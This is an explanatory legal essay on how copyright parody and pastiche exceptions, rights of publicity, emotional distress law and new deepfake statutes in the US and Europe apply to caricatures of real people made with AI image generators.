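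Every request in the main test asked for "a picture of the person", so the results don't show whether a generator that can produce a politician's photograph can also draw a good caricature. One advantage of the test is that the schoolteacher could run it without giving anyone a photograph. The faces would probably differ from one picture to the next, which would be good evidence that the generator had not learned the teacher's face. But this result would not protect the teacher from a pupil who uploads the staff photograph and asks for a cartoon.

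## What fair use and parody protect: the source picture, not the face

The pupil who uploads the staff photograph to get a cartoon of the schoolteacher may wrong both the teacher and the photographer, whose picture the pupil has copied without asking.

Copyright in a photograph or drawing normally belongs to whoever made it, unless the law gives it to an employer or a contract transfers it. It covers what that person contributed, such as the lighting, angle and framing, but not the sitter's face, which the photographer did not create. Nobody holds copyright in a face, not even their own. The teacher therefore has no copyright claim over the cartoon unless the photograph was a selfie, and the photographer cannot stop anyone else from drawing the teacher from life.

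Fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, applies only to the copyright claim, as do the European rules on parody. A user who wins on either ground defeats the photographer's claim, but the teacher's complaint remains because it falls under different laws.

### Parody and satire

US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair. They consider the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial, and the nature of the copied work, since creative works get more protection than factual ones. They also consider how much the copier took, and how the copying affects the market for the original and for licensed adaptations of it.

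The leading case on parody, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), concerns a song. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to use Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered to pay. The publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused, and the group released its version anyway. It had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. An appeal court ruled for the publisher, mainly because the group was making money from the song. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Souter's opinion held that commercial purpose is only one consideration, and that it matters less the more "transformative" the new work is, meaning the more it adds a further purpose or a different character.

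Souter distinguished parody from satire by the target of the joke. A parody comments, at least in part, on the work it borrows from, so it has to imitate that work to make its point. Satire uses the work to mock something else. Because satire "can stand on its own two feet", he wrote, the satirist must justify borrowing at all.

Suppose the prime minister's official portrait shows her at a vast desk, lit from behind so that her silver bob glows. One user asks an image generator to keep the desk and the pose but turn the glow into a halo. The result is a parody because it mocks the photograph for its flattery. Another user thinks her budget is a disaster and asks for the same portrait with the desk sinking under the waves. That image is satire, since it targets the budget and uses the photograph only as a convenient picture of her.

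Many pictures mix parody with satire, and the halo presumably mocks the prime minister too. Souter refused to presume that parodies are fair because parody often shades into satire. A judge has to ask whether a viewer could reasonably perceive the parody, then work through all four fair use factors. Whether the joke is in good taste doesn't matter. The parodist may take enough to bring the original to mind. Souter warned, however, that a parody used to advertise a product would get less indulgence than one sold for its own sake.

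### Warhol's portrait of Prince

The Supreme Court returned to fair use in a dispute over a stylised portrait of the musician Prince. Lynn Goldsmith photographed him in her studio in 1981 and kept the copyright. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use one black-and-white portrait, once, as a reference for an illustration. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen from the photograph and, without Goldsmith's knowledge, 15 more works.

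After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of those works, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received nothing. When she complained, the foundation sued her, asking a court to declare the series lawful. The trial judge found fair use, but the appeal court found that all four factors favoured Goldsmith.

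Only the first fair use factor reached the Supreme Court in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), and Justice Sotomayor and six colleagues decided it for Goldsmith. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him, and the foundation had licensed its picture for money. Sotomayor accepted that *Orange Prince* might portray him as an icon while the photograph simply shows a man. But she held that new meaning counts only to the extent that it gives the use a different purpose. Copyright owners also control adaptations, and that control would be worth little if new meaning were enough, because nearly every adaptation adds some.

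The foundation also argued that Warhol was commenting on how celebrity dehumanises people. Sotomayor treated this argument much as Souter had treated satire. The comment had no bearing on Goldsmith's photograph, so it could not explain why Warhol needed hers. She ruled that the photograph's usefulness to him was not a good enough reason to copy it.

Neither Prince nor his estate took part in the lawsuit, and the fact that people could recognise him gave nobody a claim. If anything, that hurt the foundation's case, because a magazine that wants a portrait of Prince can use either picture only if readers can recognise him.

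The decision is narrow, and the majority gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make the series, show it or sell the originals. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the court, compares the series with Warhol's prints of soup cans, which were fair because nobody used them to advertise soup. On the same reasoning, the foundation might still claim fair use for showing the Prince pictures in a museum, since the same image can be fair in one use and unfair in another.

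Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts. She accused the majority of treating creativity as "a trifling part of the fair-use inquiry", as quoted in The New Republic. She drew on centuries of borrowing, from Shakespeare's use of the poet Arthur Brooke to Francis Bacon's reworking of a papal portrait by Velázquez. IPWatchdog's *Dissent Says SCOTUS Ruling Against Warhol Foundation on Fair Use* (2023) quotes her as writing, "If Warhol does not get credit for transformative copying, who will?"

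The justices disagreed about how specifically to describe a picture's purpose. The two pictures share a purpose if it is "a portrait of Prince for a magazine", but not if it is "a Warhol of Prince", since an editor who wanted a Warhol would not have settled for the photograph. Kagan seems to me to explain better why Condé Nast chose that cover, but Sotomayor has the better answer about the consequences of Kagan's view. Image generators make Sotomayor's worry more pressing, because anyone can now give a photograph a new style by typing a few words. If a new style were enough for fair use, photographers would have little left to license to illustrators.

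Warhol mostly changed the surface of the photograph, replacing skin and light with flat colour, and kept much of its geometry. The judgment includes a figure with his portrait laid over Goldsmith's photograph. A caricature changes the proportions as well, so less of the photograph remains. That helps the caricaturist, but under the majority's reasoning the amount of change does not settle the first factor, and the judge still has to ask what the new picture is for.

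### Parody and pastiche in Europe

European Union copyright law has a list of exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. A 2001 directive lets member states permit the use of a work "for the purpose of caricature, parody or pastiche". A 2019 directive made this exception mandatory, in an article about platforms that host user uploads. Germany's version took effect on 7 June 2021, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2026).

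The CJEU defined parody in a case about a calendar that depicted the mayor of Ghent. Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out the calendars at the city's New Year reception in January 2011. The cover imitated that of a 1961 comic book in the *Suske en Wiske* series, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to people who scramble for them. On the calendar, the mayor was throwing the coins, and the people picking them up wore veils or were people of colour. The heirs of the comic's author, Willy Vandersteen, and others who held rights in the books sued, but the mayor did not.

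In *Deckmyn en Vrijheidsfonds v Vandersteen* (2014), the CJEU set only two conditions for a parody. It must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it must be an expression of humour or mockery. The court rejected the argument of Vandersteen's heirs that a parody must, among other things, ridicule the work it copies. A parody need not be original in any further way, name its source or be about its source. Deckmyn's drawing used a comic to mock a politician. Under *Campbell* that looks like satire, and Deckmyn would have had to justify the borrowing, but in Europe it could count as parody.

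Even when a parody meets both conditions, a national court must strike a fair balance between the copyright holder's interests and the parodist's freedom of expression. The heirs said that the drawing carried a discriminatory message. The CJEU left that for the Belgian court to assess, but held that, if the drawing did carry such a message, the heirs had a legitimate interest in keeping the comic from being associated with it. Someone who turns a press photograph into a racist caricature might therefore lose a copyright case against the photographer in Europe, whatever the person in the picture does.

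A picture that isn't funny has to qualify as pastiche, the third term in the exception, whose meaning was uncertain until 2026. The test case again came from music. In 1997 the producers of the song "Nur mir", among them Moses Pelham, copied two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 Kraftwerk track and looped it under the whole song. Members of the band sued in 1999, and the case reached the CJEU twice.

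In its second ruling, on 14 April 2026, the CJEU held that pastiche covers creations that evoke an earlier work and differ from it in order to engage with it in an artistic or creative dialogue "recognisable as such". The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarises the reasoning. If a pastiche had to be humorous, the word would add nothing to parody. If it covered anything that evokes a work and differs from it, the separate exceptions for caricature and parody would be redundant. Tributes, imitations of style and critical responses can all qualify. Somebody who knows the earlier work must be able to recognise the dialogue, but the maker's private intention is irrelevant. The ruling also excludes concealed imitation and plagiarism, as IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) points out.

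The case then went back to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which ruled for Pelham on 3 September 2026. According to Klassen-Rock (2026), the court held in *Metall auf Metall* that the sample infringed Kraftwerk's reproduction rights but was lawful as pastiche. The ruling ended the dispute after 27 years.

The ruling is more generous to musicians than to someone who wants a photograph restyled. If a user asks for a press photograph of the prime minister as an oil painting, the result is noticeably different and may well evoke the original. But someone who knows the photograph would probably see just a picture of the prime minister, not a response to the photograph. *Orange Prince* might have the same problem, since it seems to be about Prince and fame rather than Goldsmith's picture.

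### One press photograph, two complaints

Suppose a user downloads a news agency's photograph of the prime minister giving a speech, uploads it to an image generator and asks for a caricature. The agency owns the copyright.

A court hearing the agency's claim would look at what the caricature took from the photograph. If the program draws her as a ship's captain, in a new pose and lighting, it may keep only her chin, bob and glasses. Those identify her, but the photographer didn't create them, so the finished picture may contain nothing that belongs to the agency. The upload still copied the whole photograph, and none of these cases decided whether that copying is fair by itself.

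The agency has a stronger claim if the caricature keeps the photograph's composition. An American judge would probably class the picture as satire, because it mocks the politician, not the photograph. If the user sells the caricature to a magazine to illustrate a story about her, the facts are close to those in Goldsmith, although mockery gives a caricature a more distinct purpose than a commemorative cover had. If the user sends it to friends, the agency loses little. On the market factor, the agency could cite the $400 that *Vanity Fair* paid, which shows that magazines buy photographs as references for artists. The user could reply that a news photograph is closer to a factual record than a song is, so the second factor weighs less heavily against copying it.

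To count as a parody in Europe, a caricature must evoke the photograph, differ noticeably from it and be funny or mocking, but it need not be about the photograph. The court must then find the balance fair. An exaggerated face will usually be different enough and funny or mocking. It is less certain to evoke the photograph, because millions of people know the prime minister's face and hardly any of them could pick out one agency picture of her. For copyright, the relevant audience is the people who know the source picture. If nobody could connect the caricature with the photograph, it may not count as a parody, but the agency would also have trouble showing that the caricature took anything protected.

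None of this bears on the prime minister's own complaint, and changing the source picture shows how separate the two are.

| How the user got the caricature | Could a photographer complain? | Could the prime minister complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded an agency photograph without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded the same photograph with the agency's licence | No | Yes |
| Uploaded a photograph the user took at a rally | No | Yes |
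| Uploaded an agency photograph with only the prime minister's agreement | Yes | No |
| Typed her name and uploaded nothing | Only if the result reproduces a photograph from the training data | Yes |

A "yes" means only that the person has something to complain about, and the complaint may well fail. The prime minister would first have to show that the caricature identifies her, which would be easy, and then that the law gives her a right against it. In Germany, the agency's licence would not replace the consent that the 1907 statute generally requires from the person shown. In the United States, her most likely claim is the right of publicity, if the user made commercial use of the caricature. Some courts there decide such claims with the transformative use test. The test takes its name and central idea from copyright, but the courts weigh the new expression against the use of her identity,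 not against the photograph.

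## When a recognisable caricature is protected expression

The right of publicity varies from state to state, and California has one of the fullest versions, which the California Supreme Court (2001) described in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc*. In California a person can sue someone who uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or on a product without consent. The right passes to heirs, who now hold it for 70 years after the person's death. It has exceptions for news, sports reports and political campaigns, and the part that covers dead people also exempts books, films and single original works of art. A mug with a caricature on it is a product, so a seller who has no consent usually needs a defence, most often the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech.

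The U.S. Supreme Court has considered how a performer's rights fit with free speech only once, in a 1977 case about a television station that broadcast the whole act of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball. The court let Zacchini sue but gave no general method for weighing the two, so state and lower federal courts have had to devise their own.

### The Three Stooges in charcoal

Gary Saderup, who had drawn celebrities in charcoal for more than 25 years, drew the Three Stooges, a slapstick trio whose films date mostly from the 1930s and 1940s. He sold the drawing as prints and on T-shirts without permission from the company that owned the dead comedians' rights. Saderup made $75,000, and the trial judge ordered him to pay that sum in damages plus $150,000 for the company's legal fees.

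The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the award but rejected the lower courts' reasoning that copies made for sale were not speech. Justice Mosk wrote that a printed book gets no less protection than its manuscript, and that T-shirts, like newspapers, can carry ideas. He also accepted that Saderup's prints were expressive works, not advertisements.

Mosk took the idea of a "transformative" work from the first fair use factor in copyright but did not adopt the other factors. Under his test, a judge asks whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. The artist must have expressed something other than the likeness itself. In close cases the judge can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the fame of the person shown. The artist will generally win if it doesn't, and may still win if it does.

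The reasoning behind the test is economic. A parody takes little from a star's income because it is a poor substitute for the conventional portrait that a fan would buy. Mosk also held that the right lets celebrities control the sale of their image but not suppress unwelcome portrayals.

Saderup argued that every portrait must be protected because every portrait involves artistic choices. Mosk agreed about the choices but found that Saderup had used his skill to make a conventional picture that would sell because the Stooges were famous. If that picture were protected, Mosk wrote, the right of publicity would be worth little except against fake endorsements.

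Saderup lost even though his picture was obviously a drawing. Under this test, looking hand-drawn is not enough to protect an image, so a user who has an image generator turn a film star's portrait into charcoal and prints it on T-shirts is in much the same position as Saderup.

### Two musicians as half-worms

Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers from Texas, were well-known musicians with long white hair and albinism. In the 1990s DC Comics published a series about a gunslinger called Jonah Hex. Two issues featured villains named Johnny and Edgar *Autumn*, who were half human and half worm, with pale faces and long white hair. One wore a tall hat like Johnny Winter's. Hex and his companions shot them dead. The issue that introduced the Autumn brothers was called *Autumns of Our Discontent*, after Shakespeare's "winter of our discontent".

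The Winters sued, and in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) the California Supreme Court accepted that readers could recognise them. Justice Chin called the villains "less-than-subtle evocations" of the brothers. The court still ruled for DC Comics, because the brothers were only part of the material from which the writers had made a larger story, and drawings of worm-like villains would not satisfy a fan who wanted a picture of the Winters.

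Chin also rejected two arguments that might have mattered under copyright law. The Winters said the comics were not a parody of them, and the appeal court had agreed. Chin held that a work can be parody, satire or caricature, as long as it is transformative. The halo and the sinking desk in the prime minister's portrait would therefore be treated alike under this test, though only the halo is a parody for copyright purposes. The Winters also had evidence that DC Comics had used their names to sell the series. Chin thought that irrelevant to whether the First Amendment protected the comics, although he left open a separate claim about the advertising.

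He added that a judge can often settle such a case early by looking at the work and, if necessary, an ordinary picture of the person. This may matter to a cartoonist as much as the test itself, because a defence that takes years is expensive even when it succeeds.

The Winters complained mostly that the comics portrayed them as "vile, depraved, stupid, cowardly, subhuman individuals". That complaint carries no weight under the test. The worm bodies that made the portrayal insulting also helped DC Comics win, because they made it a poor substitute for a portrait.

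### Where the rule gives clear answers and where it doesn't

Other courts have since applied the test to singers, athletes and a reality television star. The Ninth Circuit's *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013), usually called *Keller* after the quarterback who brought it, summarises several of these cases.

In *Kirby v. Sega*, the singer Kierin Kirby claimed that a game company had based a character named Ulala on her, down to a version of her catchphrase, "ooh la la". The California Court of Appeal held that Ulala, a very tall, thin news reporter in the 25th century, was new enough to be protected expression. A different panel of the same court reached the opposite result in *No Doubt v. Activision*. The band No Doubt had licensed its members' likenesses for a music game, but players could make the figures sing other people's songs. The court found that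 the figures were exact copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous, and that the rest of the game didn't change that.

Samuel Keller and Ryan Hart, both college quarterbacks, sued Electronic Arts over its *NCAA Football* games. The company tried to reproduce every team as closely as possible and sent equipment managers questionnaires about the players' habits. The virtual Arizona State quarterback had Keller's number, height, weight, hair, skin tone, facial features and throwing hand. The company left his name off the shirt and changed his home town, but users could load the real names themselves. Hart's figure, like Hart, wore number 13 for Rutgers University, stood 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 197 pounds. According to Smolla (2013), a law professor, the judges also noted that it matched his hairstyle and the accessories he wore on the field.

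In the Third Circuit's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013), the company conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had violated Hart's right of publicity and relied entirely on free speech. The judges could therefore consider protection without deciding whether Hart was identifiable. Two of the three ruled for Hart, and two of three in the Ninth Circuit ruled for Keller. Each ruling only refused to end its case in the company's favour, so neither made the company liable, but it had lost its main defence.

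The judges in *Hart* all accepted the Stooges test, as *It's in the Game* (2013), a Temple Law Review case note, points out, but they differed over what to apply it to. The majority looked at the figure of the quarterback, which the company had made as literal as it could. Judge Ambro, dissenting, looked at the whole game, including its stadiums, crowds, invented recruits and thirty-season careers, as did Judge Thomas in his *Keller* dissent. *Winter* can support either approach, because Chin relied on the larger story but the worms were also transformed individually.

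Two older cases make the law less clear. In 1996, five years before Mosk wrote, the Tenth Circuit protected the parody baseball cards featuring "Treasury Bonds". It weighed the interests directly and reasoned that the cards commented on famous players in an important business and were unlikely to cost the players much. Mosk later described that result as consistent with his test. The other case concerned Rick Rush's painting celebrating Tiger Woods's victory in the 1997 Masters golf tournament, which showed Woods in three poses with past champions looking down on him. Woods's company, ETW, sued the publisher, Jireh, and in 2003 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Jireh by two votes to one. The majority considered the combination of images transformative, but the dissenting judge saw little difference between Rush's Woods and Saderup's Stooges.

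| Work | Literal likeness? | Shown doing what made them famous? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stooges T-shirts | Yes | Posed in character | Rights owner won |
| Half-worm villains | No | No | Publisher won |
| Ulala, the space reporter | No | No | Game company won |
| No Doubt in a music game | Yes | Yes | Free speech defence failed |
| College quarterbacks | Yes | Yes | Free speech defence failed |
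| Tiger Woods collage | Yes | Yes | Publisher won |
| Parody baseball cards | No, caricatured | Yes, mockingly | Card company won |

In these cases, the courts protected every distorted likeness but only one literal one, Rush's painting of Woods. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the rulings against the football games, which surrounded their athletes with far more invented material than Rush did.

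An earlier Ninth Circuit case shows that a cartoon element doesn't guarantee an early win for the defendant. A Hallmark birthday card put a photograph of Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body, in a scene much like one from her television series *The Simple Life*. The judges thought the basic setting was the same in both and would not rule for Hallmark without a trial.

### A caricature with nothing else in it

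Most of the caricatures that won in court came with a joke or a story, but an image generator prompted for a "caricature of" a celebrity may supply neither. Suppose three sellers print a film star on mugs. The first uses an accurate oil portrait, the second a portrait with the star's nose and jaw exaggerated by a quarter, and the third a drawing of the star as a vulture picking at the script of a failed film. The first is close to Saderup's drawing and would probably lose. The third would probably win, since the vulture is a comment on the star's career.

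The second mug is difficult because a mild caricature drawn in line may be just what a fan would buy. Mosk's assumption that fans don't want distorted pictures as souvenirs is plausible for a grotesque drawing, but the Stanford students who ranked drawings of their colleagues in 1987 put slightly exaggerated ones first on average. Such a mug could compete directly with licensed portraits, and its maker has added only a truer-seeming likeness, which doesn't count as other expression under the test. A court might still protect it simply as a "distortion", but a careful court should ask what the exaggeration is for.

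It is also unclear whose expression a generated caricature is. Mosk asked whether the work had become "primarily the defendant's own expression". A seller who typed a single line and printed the result has contributed less than Saderup, who lost despite his skill and 25 years of experience. But judges are supposed to examine the work, not the effort. If the generator gives the star a vulture's body without being asked, the picture is just as poor a substitute for a portrait as if a cartoonist had thought of it. This economic reasoning favours the seller, but Mosk's wording does not.

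Mosk also noted that giving away unlicensed T-shirts as a tribute might deserve more protection than selling them, but he did not decide the question. This question affects far more people, because most users of image generators sell nothing.

### Three objections to the test

The oldest objection is that judges should not rate art. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned against it in a 1903 copyright case about circus posters. The law firm Paul, Weiss cited him in criticising the Stooges decision, which it said rested on "a highly subjective test". Mosk had tried to prevent this objection by writing that vulgar work counts as much as refined work, and that the inquiry is "more quantitative than qualitative", a matter of whether imitation or creation predominates.

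That answer deals with vulgarity but not with how a work is interpreted. Mosk suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley might well be protected because Warhol had turned them into an ironic comment on celebrity, and he cited a book about Warhol in support. Someone who had never read any criticism might see only a coloured photograph of Monroe. The secondary question makes this worse, because courts presume that a work is transformative if its value comes from the artist's reputation. Warhol's fame would help him there, but an unknown artist who made the same picture would not have that advantage. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court gave little weight to the same comment on celebrity in the copyright dispute over Warhol's portrait of Prince.

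A second complaint is that the test penalises realism. Saderup said it was unjust to protect mockery of the Stooges but not a respectful portrait. Mosk answered that he was not ranking one kind of picture above the other, and that whoever had the right to sell respectful portraits could still make them. This reply is fair for souvenirs but works less well for art that aims for accuracy, such as a biographical film, in which an actor made up to look like a real person does what made that person famous. Taken literally, the reasoning in *Keller* would deny such a film protection.

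Courts have avoided that result, partly because Mosk counted factual reporting and fiction among the things that can make a work transformative. In 2018 a California appeal court threw out a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama in which another actress played her. But it isn't obvious why a drama can depict de Havilland accurately and a football game can't depict Hart accurately, unless games get less protection than films, a distinction the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected. The *Hart v. EA amici brief in support of petition for rehearing* (2013), filed by outside groups, argued that the *Hart* decision cast doubt on protection for much more than video games.

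The third problem, which may be the most serious for anyone who publishes nationally, is that courts don't all use the same test. CCB Journal, a magazine for company lawyers, describes the three that the Third Circuit compared in *Hart*. The *Rogers* test began with a suit by the dancer Ginger Rogers over the title of a Fellini film. It gives artists the most room because it generally allows them to use a celebrity's name if the use has some relevance to the work and isn't a disguised advertisement. In *Keller*, the Ninth Circuit declined to use it for publicity rights, reasoning that judges had designed it for trademark-type claims about misleading consumers.

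Missouri's predominant use test is at the other extreme. A judge asks whether the maker was mainly exploiting the commercial value of someone's identity or mainly making an expressive comment. The case that produced the test resembles *Winter*. Todd McFarlane's comic *Spawn* included a mafia boss who was named after Tony Twist, an ice hockey player known for fighting, but did not look like him. In 2003 Missouri's highest court refused to protect the comic, and a jury later awarded Twist $15 million. The Winters got nothing that same year, though the villains based on them had their hair, hat and first names. Tushnet (2013), a law professor who criticised *Hart* on her blog, calls the Missouri test "execrable". It seems the hardest of the three for a cartoonist to work with, since nearly every cartoonist who sells a drawing of a celebrity hopes the fame will help sell it.

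### Mockery that nobody would believe

A person who loses a publicity rights claim may still sue over the insult itself. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock advertisement for the drink Campari in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print labelled it a parody. Falwell sued for libel and for the intentional infliction of emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because no reader could reasonably have thought the piece described real events, but awarded him $200,000 for the distress.

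The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award without dissent in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Chief Justice Rehnquist held that a public figure can't recover for distress over such a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. *Hustler*'s intent to wound didn't change the result, he reasoned, because political cartoonists usually have the same intent. He cited examples from a drawing of George Washington as an ass to cartoons that exaggerated Franklin Roosevelt's jaw and cigarette holder. Falwell's lawyers proposed distinguishing "outrageous" satire from the ordinary kind, but Rehnquist replied that this would let jurors award damages based on their tastes or their dislike of the speaker.

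Hustler's mock advertisement identified Falwell by name and photograph, but it was protected because readers could not reasonably take it as fact. A grotesque cartoon of the prime minister drunk at the wheel of her ship is protected for the same reason. A lifelike picture of her drunk at a real summit might not be, because viewers could believe it happened.

Rehnquist's holding covers public figures and public officials. A schoolteacher drawn in a pupil's obscene cartoon is probably a private person, so the holding wouldn't block a claim for emotional distress. In a libel case, a private person generally has to show only carelessness, not deliberate or reckless falsehood. But the libel claim would still be weak if nobody believed the drawing.

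### The limit in Germany

Germany's constitution also protects artistic freedom, but the country's Federal Constitutional Court reached a different result a year before *Falwell*. The left-wing magazine *konkret* had published caricatures by Rainer Hachfeld that showed Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig in judicial dress. The caricatures implied that the courts served Strauß. Strauß filed a criminal complaint, and the courts convicted Hachfeld of insult.

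In 1987 the Constitutional Court upheld the conviction. It accepted that the drawings were art and that caricaturists work by exaggeration, so judges have to separate a satire's core message from its form and be more lenient about the form. The court would have allowed a drawing that showed a politician as an animal to bring out something in his character. But the judges concluded that Hachfeld aimed to strip Strauß of his dignity by portraying his sexual behaviour, which belongs to the most protected part of private life. Because the constitution treats human dignity as inviolable, they did not weigh the attack on it against artistic freedom.

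The American and German courts agreed about nearly everything before that step. Both targets were powerful and instantly recognisable, both pictures were sexual, and no reader could have believed either. Rehnquist refused to let a jury decide when satire goes too far, while the German judges decided it themselves. The German approach gives a person some protection even when nobody is deceived, but it lets judges say what a drawing "really" aims at. Hachfeld could answer that he drew the pigs to attack how Strauß used power.

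### AI-made pictures reach the courts

On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, a California company, and its two founders in a federal court in Manhattan. PlayVision makes a betting research app called Bron, which is also James's nickname. According to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026), which quotes the complaint, the company advertised the app with an AI-generated figure scrolling through bets on NBA games in a locker room. The figure had James's tattoos and voice, and wore a number 23 shirt with "Bron" on it. Reposts helped the advertisement reach about a million views. NBA rules forbid players to bet on the league's games, so James argues that PlayVision accused him of misconduct as well as faking his endorsement.

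CBS News' *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app* (2026) reports that James is suing PlayVision under trademark law and the right of publicity. He wants damages, the money PlayVision earned, and an order against further use of his identity. His lawyers had written to PlayVision on 5 November. According to the complaint, the company then took the advertisement off its own accounts and promised to rename the app. When James filed, it was not clear whether PlayVision would contest the suit.

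The suit is unlikely to clarify when caricature is protected, because the figure of James was realistic and advertised somebody else's product. An advertisement that falsely implies an endorsement gets no First Amendment protection, even in California, where Mosk gave artists broad protection. The made-up locker room adds little, since it is an ordinary setting for a basketball player.

404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company Making Pregnant Videos* describes an earlier dispute that comes closer. People used an AI tool and online community to make videos of NBA stars, some of which showed James pregnant, and the tool's creators said they had received a letter from his lawyers. Nobody is likely to believe that James is pregnant, so *Falwell* would make a distress claim hard to win, and a fan who wanted a portrait would not choose one of these videos. In these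 respects the videos resemble the half-worms, but DC Comics had written the story it was defending, whereas the tool's users, not its creators, thought of the joke. In *Hart*, customers' ability to change the quarterback's appearance did not help Electronic Arts' defence, and a company that sells an image generator may find it just as hard to rely on its users' jokes.

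## Laws that draw the line at realism

The United States has no general federal law against imitating a person by computer, so LeBron James had to sue PlayVision under trademark law and state law. Legislators in America and Europe have been trying to fill that gap since about 2020. The older rules, such as the right of publicity and Germany's statute of 1907, mostly depend on whether viewers can tell who is in a picture, so they can cover a cartoon as easily as a photograph. Most of the newer laws also require the picture to look real, which excludes nearly every caricature.

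### What counts as real

The leading American proposal, the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated representation that is both "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. Two of the four questions about the cartoon ship's captain therefore matter under the bill: whether viewers recognise the prime minister and, roughly, whether the picture could pass for a photograph. An ink drawing of her meets only the recognition requirement, so the bill would not cover it, however cruel or profitable it was.

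The maker's intention matters less. Someone who publishes a replica is liable only if they know that it is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. The bill also exempts a purely coincidental resemblance if the person is not publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value, so the woman in Leeds whose face turned up on an invented shopkeeper would probably have no claim. The bill does not specify who must be able to identify the person. Colleagues would readily identify the schoolteacher in a lifelike picture, but almost nobody else would, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

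The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, covers only intimate pictures and sets a stricter standard of realism. It makes it a crime to publish some of these pictures, including "digital forgeries", without the person's consent. The Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 12*) defines a forgery as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. A distinguishing mark such as a birthmark can identify someone, so a picture taken from behind, like the one of Susan Cohen, might qualify. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The Act does not name parody as an exception, although the public concern condition may sometimes serve as one.

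The European Union's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This definition depends on resemblance rather than recognition, and a faked photograph of a burning bridge with nobody in it can meet it. The Act doesn't forbid deepfakes, but since 2 August 2026 people who use AI professionally to make one have had to disclose that the content is artificial. People who use it privately have no such duty. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

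"Highly realistic" describes how a picture looks, while the other two definitions depend on what a viewer would conclude from it. A face with photographic skin and a grossly enlarged chin would probably fail the two viewer-based definitions, but its texture might still make it "highly realistic". The videos of a pregnant LeBron James raise the same difficulty. NO FAKES could well cover them, and their makers would then have to argue that they were parody.

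Labels have a different effect under each law. The EU rule requires only that deepfakes be labelled. Under NO FAKES, disclosing that AI made a replica is no defence, which makes sense because the bill is meant to give people control over their own image as well as protect viewers from deception. The effect under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is less clear. A large "AI-generated" banner across a fake nude might make the picture distinguishable from an authentic one, but the picture would still humiliate the woman shown.

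### State laws and the Danish bill

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is aimed at AI imitations of singers but has no realism requirement. It gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, so a recognisable cartoon on a product can violate it. News reports, criticism, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

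California instead defines a digital replica almost exactly as NO FAKES does. One of its laws makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a company replace a performer's own work with a replica. Another requires the heirs' consent before anyone puts a dead celebrity's replica in a film or sound recording, with exceptions that include news, satire and parody. Both took effect in January 2025. The state's right of publicity for dead people had exempted films, and the second law now covers replicas in them, but it does not cover drawings.

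New York has a similar law on performers' contracts, whose test is whether a layperson could readily tell the simulation from the performer's real voice or likeness. It needs no parody exception because it regulates only agreements with the performer, but the state's separate law on replicas of dead performers has one. New Yorkers still rely on the 1903 statute when an advertisement uses a cartoon of a living person.

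Denmark's proposal has attracted wide attention because it would amend the Copyright Act, and copyright does not normally protect a face. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) critically examine this choice in *Copyright or personality rights?* and describe the central clause as protection against the unauthorised sharing of realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical traits. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), using copyright law has a practical purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to deal with notices about illegal content, including copyright infringements, and the Danish clause would give people a legal basis for reporting deepfakes to them.

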